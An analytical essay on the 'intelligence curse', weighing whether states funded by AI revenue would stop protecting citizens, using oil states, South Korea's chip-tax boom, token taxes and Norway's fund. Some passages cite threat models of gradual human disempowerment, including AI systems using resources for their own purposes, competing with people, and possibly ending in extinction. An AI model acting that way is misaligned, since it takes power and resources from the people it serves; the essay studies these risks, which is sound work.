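*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways states now depend on citizens. Citizens pay most of the taxes. They also staff the police and the army, so a government can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, and soldiers may refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, and the coup collapsed. Finally, citizens write, interpret and enforce the law, which lets a judge or an official soften it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states might automate these jobs to avoid falling behind rivals, even if no one plans to abandon the public.

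Both works are mostly about wages, education and political influence, where a government's loss of motive should do more damage than it does to the provision of cheap vaccines. But their arguments also cover protection from catastrophe. Drago and Laine write that, at worst, nobody would step in to save people who could no longer support themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

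### Most Saudis and Omanis are not destitute

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use oil states as a warning. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", largely because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Output per person in 2024 was roughly $35,000 in Saudi Arabia and $20,000 in Oman. The UN's economic commission for the region estimated in 2022 that about 14% of Saudi citizens and 10% of Omani citizens were poor, by standards well above the international line for extreme poverty. Child death rates in both countries are also so low that most families are almost certainly not destitute.

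The claim has been true of Venezuela in some recent years. In a national household survey by Andrés Bello Catholic University, about 77% of people were in extreme poverty in 2021 and about half were in 2023. But Venezuela became that poor after its oil revenue collapsed. When oil revenue was growing, between 1999 and 2012, the official poverty rate fell by about half.

Equatorial Guinea would have been a much better example of neglect by an oil-rich government. Drago and Laine are more careful, acknowledging that some rentier states build large welfare systems. Oil states treat their people so differently that the source of revenue alone can't determine that treatment, and there is no obvious reason AI revenue would be different.

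### How far governments are from living on AI

Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell when the curse has begun. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If it rose towards the shares that Norway and Saudi Arabia get from oil, governments would be starting to depend on AI companies instead of people.

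The US federal government is a long way from being funded by AI. In the 2025 fiscal year, personal income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of its $5.2 trillion in revenue, while corporate income tax brought in about 9%. At the current corporate tax rate of 21%, AI companies would need taxable profits of about $12.5 trillion a year to supply half of that revenue, which is about two fifths of US GDP.

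South Korea may be the closest large economy to AI funding, because its two biggest chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make memory chips for AI data centres. The Korean government expected them to earn a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won (about $470 billion) in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). That would be seven times their 2025 profit. But a profit of that size, taxed at the American rate, would supply only about 2% of US federal revenue. Companies that develop AI models have so far paid less tax than the chipmakers because they spend so heavily on computing.

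Companies also pay taxes on their profits some time after earning them. The two chipmakers paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That was about 5% of national tax revenue, which was 223 trillion won according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's tax revenue grows 17.4 pct in H1* (2026).

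South Korea's government forecasts a much larger sum for 2027, 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax from all companies, which would exceed income tax for the first time since 2012 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Financial News (2026) puts total government revenue for that year at 880.8 trillion won, so the corporate share would be about 25%, compared with the 30% or so of revenue that Norway got from petroleum in 2025.

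The comparison exaggerates Korea's dependence on AI, since many other companies pay corporate tax. Korea's boom also still enriches workers. The government expected income tax revenue to rise by 17% in 2026, partly because of bonuses for chip workers. Korea's sources of revenue may be starting to resemble an oil state's, but it still needs its people's work more than an oil state does.

### Revenue that might not run out

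An oil state has some reason to prepare for its wells running dry or other countries no longer buying its oil. Drago and Laine argue that an AI-funded state would have no such reason, because AI can't run out. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) similarly predicts that revenue from AI services would be continuous and compound as the systems improved, instead of following commodity prices.

Korea's experience so far suggests that revenue from AI can be unstable. Its corporate tax revenue fell by 40% between 2022 and 2024, from 103.6 to 62.5 trillion won, as the chip market slumped. Sales of AI services might be steadier than chip sales, but competition could drive down the price of those services.

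Steadier revenue would help with some kinds of protection. In Angola and Venezuela, vaccination suffered when the oil price fell, and a government with a reliable income would have less excuse for letting vaccines run out. But rulers with a reliable income would also never have to plan for a time when they needed taxpayers again.

### Foreign and private owners

Most governments own the oil under their territory, so foreign companies have to bargain with them to get it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that with AI, the companies are instead offering to supply the resource. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign-owned AI might lose income tax without receiving any rent. Its government would still need taxpayers, but they would have little to tax. People there could die because the state was too poor to protect them, even if its rulers wanted to. For most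 countries, this may be more likely than becoming an AI-funded state.

Irwin and colleagues want to tax AI where people use it. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and a 10% token tax would add ten cents to each dollar of sales to final consumers. Companies that provide computing power would check the number of tokens. A country could then collect the tax without hosting the AI company, though Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI-producing countries might try to block it.

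*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests a similar levy for Britain. Revenue kept rising with the tax rate, even when AI companies responded by supplying less. But that response cut Britain's output to about 78% of what it would have been without the tax.

Private ownership creates another problem even when the owners are local. A government that got most of its revenue from two companies would have a strong reason to please them. In selectorate theory's terms, the companies' owners would join the winning coalition, whoever else could vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy, much as tobacco companies did for decades. Public flood defences might then depend partly on whether those owners objected to paying for them.

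### Taxing people who no longer work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine how governments could raise money once machines can do essentially all valuable work. Taxes on labour would shrink first. Irwin and colleagues quote their formula for the most that a government could collect from labour taxes, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, labour taxes could raise at most about 46% of national income when capital gets 40% of it, and about 5% when capital gets 95%.

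Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend moving to taxes on consumption while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems later used most resources for their own purposes, governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

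A consumption tax would give governments only a weak financial reason to protect their people. If the state pays someone $100 and gets $20 back through sales tax, it still loses $80. People who live on shares in AI companies would bring in some net revenue, but the state would not lose that revenue if they died, because somebody else would inherit the shares, whereas a country loses a worker's labor when the worker dies.

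AI could therefore weaken the revenue motive more than oil has. An oil-funded ruler could start taxing people's work, as Gulf governments have begun to tax consumer spending, but a fully automated economy would have almost no work to tax. The ruler would still have a financial reason to protect data centres and power lines from floods, which might benefit people living nearby but not those elsewhere.

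How much losing the revenue motive would matter depends on how many lives it saves now. The motive can't explain why Colombian towns got cleaner water from tax money, and it didn't stop the Soviet and Chinese governments from taking grain that peasants needed to survive. Its loss would matter most for threats such as an earthquake in a remote province, which destroys output but doesn't frighten the ruler.

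### Whether people could still threaten a ruler

Oman is the most hopeful example for anyone who expects governments to stop depending on taxpayers, because its rulers expanded health care after a revolutionary threat. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this example.

They argue that a ruler who gives in to a threat has not escaped the resource curse, because he still has an incentive to neglect people. This is true, but a vaccine works just as well if the ruler paid for it out of fear, so the objection matters only if that fear might go away.

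Drago and Laine also expect such concessions to be unstable, since a ruler can always go back to repression. But in Oman, the clinics stayed open and child mortality kept falling for decades after the leftist movements disappeared. Other oil states have withdrawn concessions. Chad's government rewrote its law on oil money within three years of the first exports. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax and ended a cost-of-living allowance for public employees, but it kept vaccinating more than 90% of infants. This suggests rulers find it easier to take back money than basic health care. Oman's record can't show what a ruler would do if revolt became impossible, because its rulers could always expect trouble if they closed the clinics.

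Drago and Laine's remaining objection is that AI would make revolt nearly impossible. The oil record is little help in judging this, because no oil-funded ruler has had software that could watch everyone or armed drones that could replace soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think an advanced state might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

A selfish ruler with no tax revenue to lose could make different decisions about protecting people. The example below illustrates this using the earlier model and invented numbers.

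| Ruler's situation | Cut in chance of losing office | Value of office | Worth of measure | Cost of measure | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Oil-funded, with human police | 2 points | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | Pays |
| Automated police | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | Refuses |
| Automated police, much richer state | 0.1 points | 200,000 | 200 | 100 | Pays |
| Automated police, much cheaper measure | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | Pays |
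| Revolt impossible, richer state, cheaper measure | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |

AI could make people less dangerous to a ruler, but it could also make power more valuable and protection cheaper, so even a small remaining risk might be enough to make the ruler protect them. If the risk were zero, the ruler's only reason to protect people would be sympathy. That sympathy wouldn't need to be strong, because a measure that costs 5 takes only 0.0025% of an income of 200,000. But people should not have to rely on a ruler's sympathy, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers did not spend even small sums on clinics.

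Even if a ruler had perfect surveillance of the public, an official in his own circle who controlled the drones could use them in a coup. The threat of a coup would not help ordinary people much, though. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-funded rulers buy off rivals within the elite individually instead of extending welfare to everybody.

Elections would give people influence without a revolt, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that democracy would be enough. They think elections could continue while politicians left most decisions to AI systems, and that a government that no longer needed people's taxes or labour would lose less by taking away their rights.

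### Replacing workers, soldiers and officials

Even the richest oil states need many workers, which is partly why Gulf governments vaccinated migrants against COVID-19. If robots could do this work, the governments could send the migrants home or care less about their health. Drago and Laine expect machines to take over office work before manual work, so builders might remain useful to the state longer than accountants. Pensioners would lose little from this change, because the state's need for workers never protected them.

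The need for workers has also put people in danger, such as delivery riders in the Gulf during the missile attacks of 2026. By doing their work, machines could let such people stay in shelters, if shelters had been built.

Replacing officials with AI could help people as well as harm them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems, if people could control them, would not take bribes as human officials do. An automated building inspector might therefore enforce a code that human inspectors ignore. A ruler could also use AI analysis of satellite images to learn how large the harvest really was, which China's leaders did not know in 1959. But this information would help only if the ruler wanted to prevent a famine.

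Human officials can also keep a service running after a ruler loses interest in it, as Oman's health ministry may have done. An automated ministry could immediately obey an order to stop treating people. Courts could still overrule the order if judges remained independent, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-written laws could become too complex for people to use without help from AI.

### Whether the elite could avoid infection

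Rulers could still catch diseases, so AI should weaken their motive to prevent contagion less directly than it weakens their other motives for protecting people. Today, rulers and their families depend on guards, cooks, drivers and nurses, who may bring in infections from the rest of the city. If machines did those jobs, a small elite could isolate itself for much longer.

A fully effective vaccine would weaken the motive further, and AI might help scientists produce one within weeks of an outbreak. But such a vaccine would probably be cheap to make for the whole population.

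### Cheaper warnings, but perhaps not cheaper food

AI has already made some kinds of protection cheaper. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used an AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025, and says the AI model needs about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. Poor countries could benefit greatly from accurate forecasts that don't require a supercomputer.

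But a forecast alone isn't enough to get people out of danger. Myanmar's junta knew that Cyclone Nargis was coming and did little to evacuate those in its path, and better forecasting would not have made people in Derna trust the authorities who told them to leave.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If demand from data centres and robot factories raised the prices of these resources, food reserves and concrete shelters could cost more even as vaccine design and flood warnings became almost free. AI might then improve protection from epidemics and storms while making famine relief harder.

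Cost would probably not be the main obstacle for a government that controlled enough AI revenue. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a model of the US economy to estimate when AI could pay for a transfer to the public worth 11% of GDP, roughly enough for a basic income. If the government captures about 15% of the income that AI generates for owners of capital, AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as before. If it captures a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

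Smaller programmes are much easier to fund. In Nayebi's model, the required productivity for a programme costing a share b of GDP is

5.6 × (b / 0.11)^0.66

Even at the lower rate of capture, governments could therefore spend 1% of GDP on catastrophe protection once AI made automated tasks only about 1.15 times as productive. The exact figure depends on a simplified model of the economy, but it suggests that governments could afford to protect people from catastrophes long before they could afford to pay everyone an income.

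### Critics of the intelligence curse

Some critics doubt that AI will make workers unnecessary. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI will make many people more productive, and that workers may have more to fear from colleagues who use AI well than from AI itself. Nayebi cites evidence that many companies currently use AI to help workers rather than replace them. If this continues, governments will still have taxable workers to protect. But this evidence is about current AI, while Drago and Laine worry about systems that can do nearly everything.

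Another reader objection to *The intelligence curse* came up on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. The reader doubted the usual story about the resource curse and pointed out that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove much. The statistical evidence on oil supports that criticism. Replies on Drago and Laine's side cited political scientists who think that a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. That view is a reasonable basis for the theory, but it does not show that oil revenue causes mass deaths.

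Another reader thought that economic incentives work too slowly to be the main danger, and that people are more likely to lose power through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. Both may be right, but the ruler's incentives depend on which change comes first. If he gained automated police before AI replaced most workers, he would no longer fear his people but would still want their taxes. He would resemble Olson's stationary bandit more than the ruler of an oil state, and would have reason to protect workers but not pensioners.

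### Public funds on Norway's model

AI could also leave people much safer than they are now. Several studies found that people in oil-producing countries became healthier than they would have been without oil, even if their governments did less than the governments of equally rich countries. AI might do the same on a larger scale if enough of the money it generated reached the public. Weinzierl (2025) notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments responded to earlier economic changes, sometimes belatedly, by creating the welfare state, modern income taxes and value-added tax.

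Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the usual model for sharing a windfall. The government made its first deposit in 1996, and the fund invests its money abroad. A guideline limits government spending from the fund to its expected real return, currently about 3% a year, so that later generations can also benefit. Drago and Laine valued the fund at more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. At that value, 3% would be about $9,000 per person each year.

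Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could buy stakes in AI companies in a similar way, before taxes on labour shrink. A public fund would earn little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if AI replaced most workers, which is when governments would need the money most. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptional profits. These are voluntary, so a public stake would be more dependable.

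A sovereign wealth fund does not give a government a reason to protect people. Kuwait and Abu Dhabi also have large funds, which make their rulers even less dependent on taxpayers. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, as the economist Steinar Holden points out in a passage that Drago and Laine quote. Other countries can copy Norway's fund much more easily than its institutions.

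Kulveit and colleagues see a further danger in relying on the state to share the money. If most people lived on government payments, the government could threaten to cut them off, and people would have no taxes to withhold in return. Giving citizens their own shares in AI companies, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, would reduce this problem by providing some income that did not depend on officials' goodwill. A government could still confiscate the shares.

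South Korea is about to try part of Norway's approach. Its new Future Fund will hold surplus tax revenue from the chip boom and should start in 2027 with at least 200 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The economist Lee Tae-suk warned that the fund could give policymakers too much discretion over the money. The opposition wanted to use the windfall to repay government debt. Under a compromise, the government can change the fund's spending by up to 20% without parliament's approval, rather than the 30% it had proposed, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Parliament obtained that limit while the government still depended on voters and on taxes from people's work.
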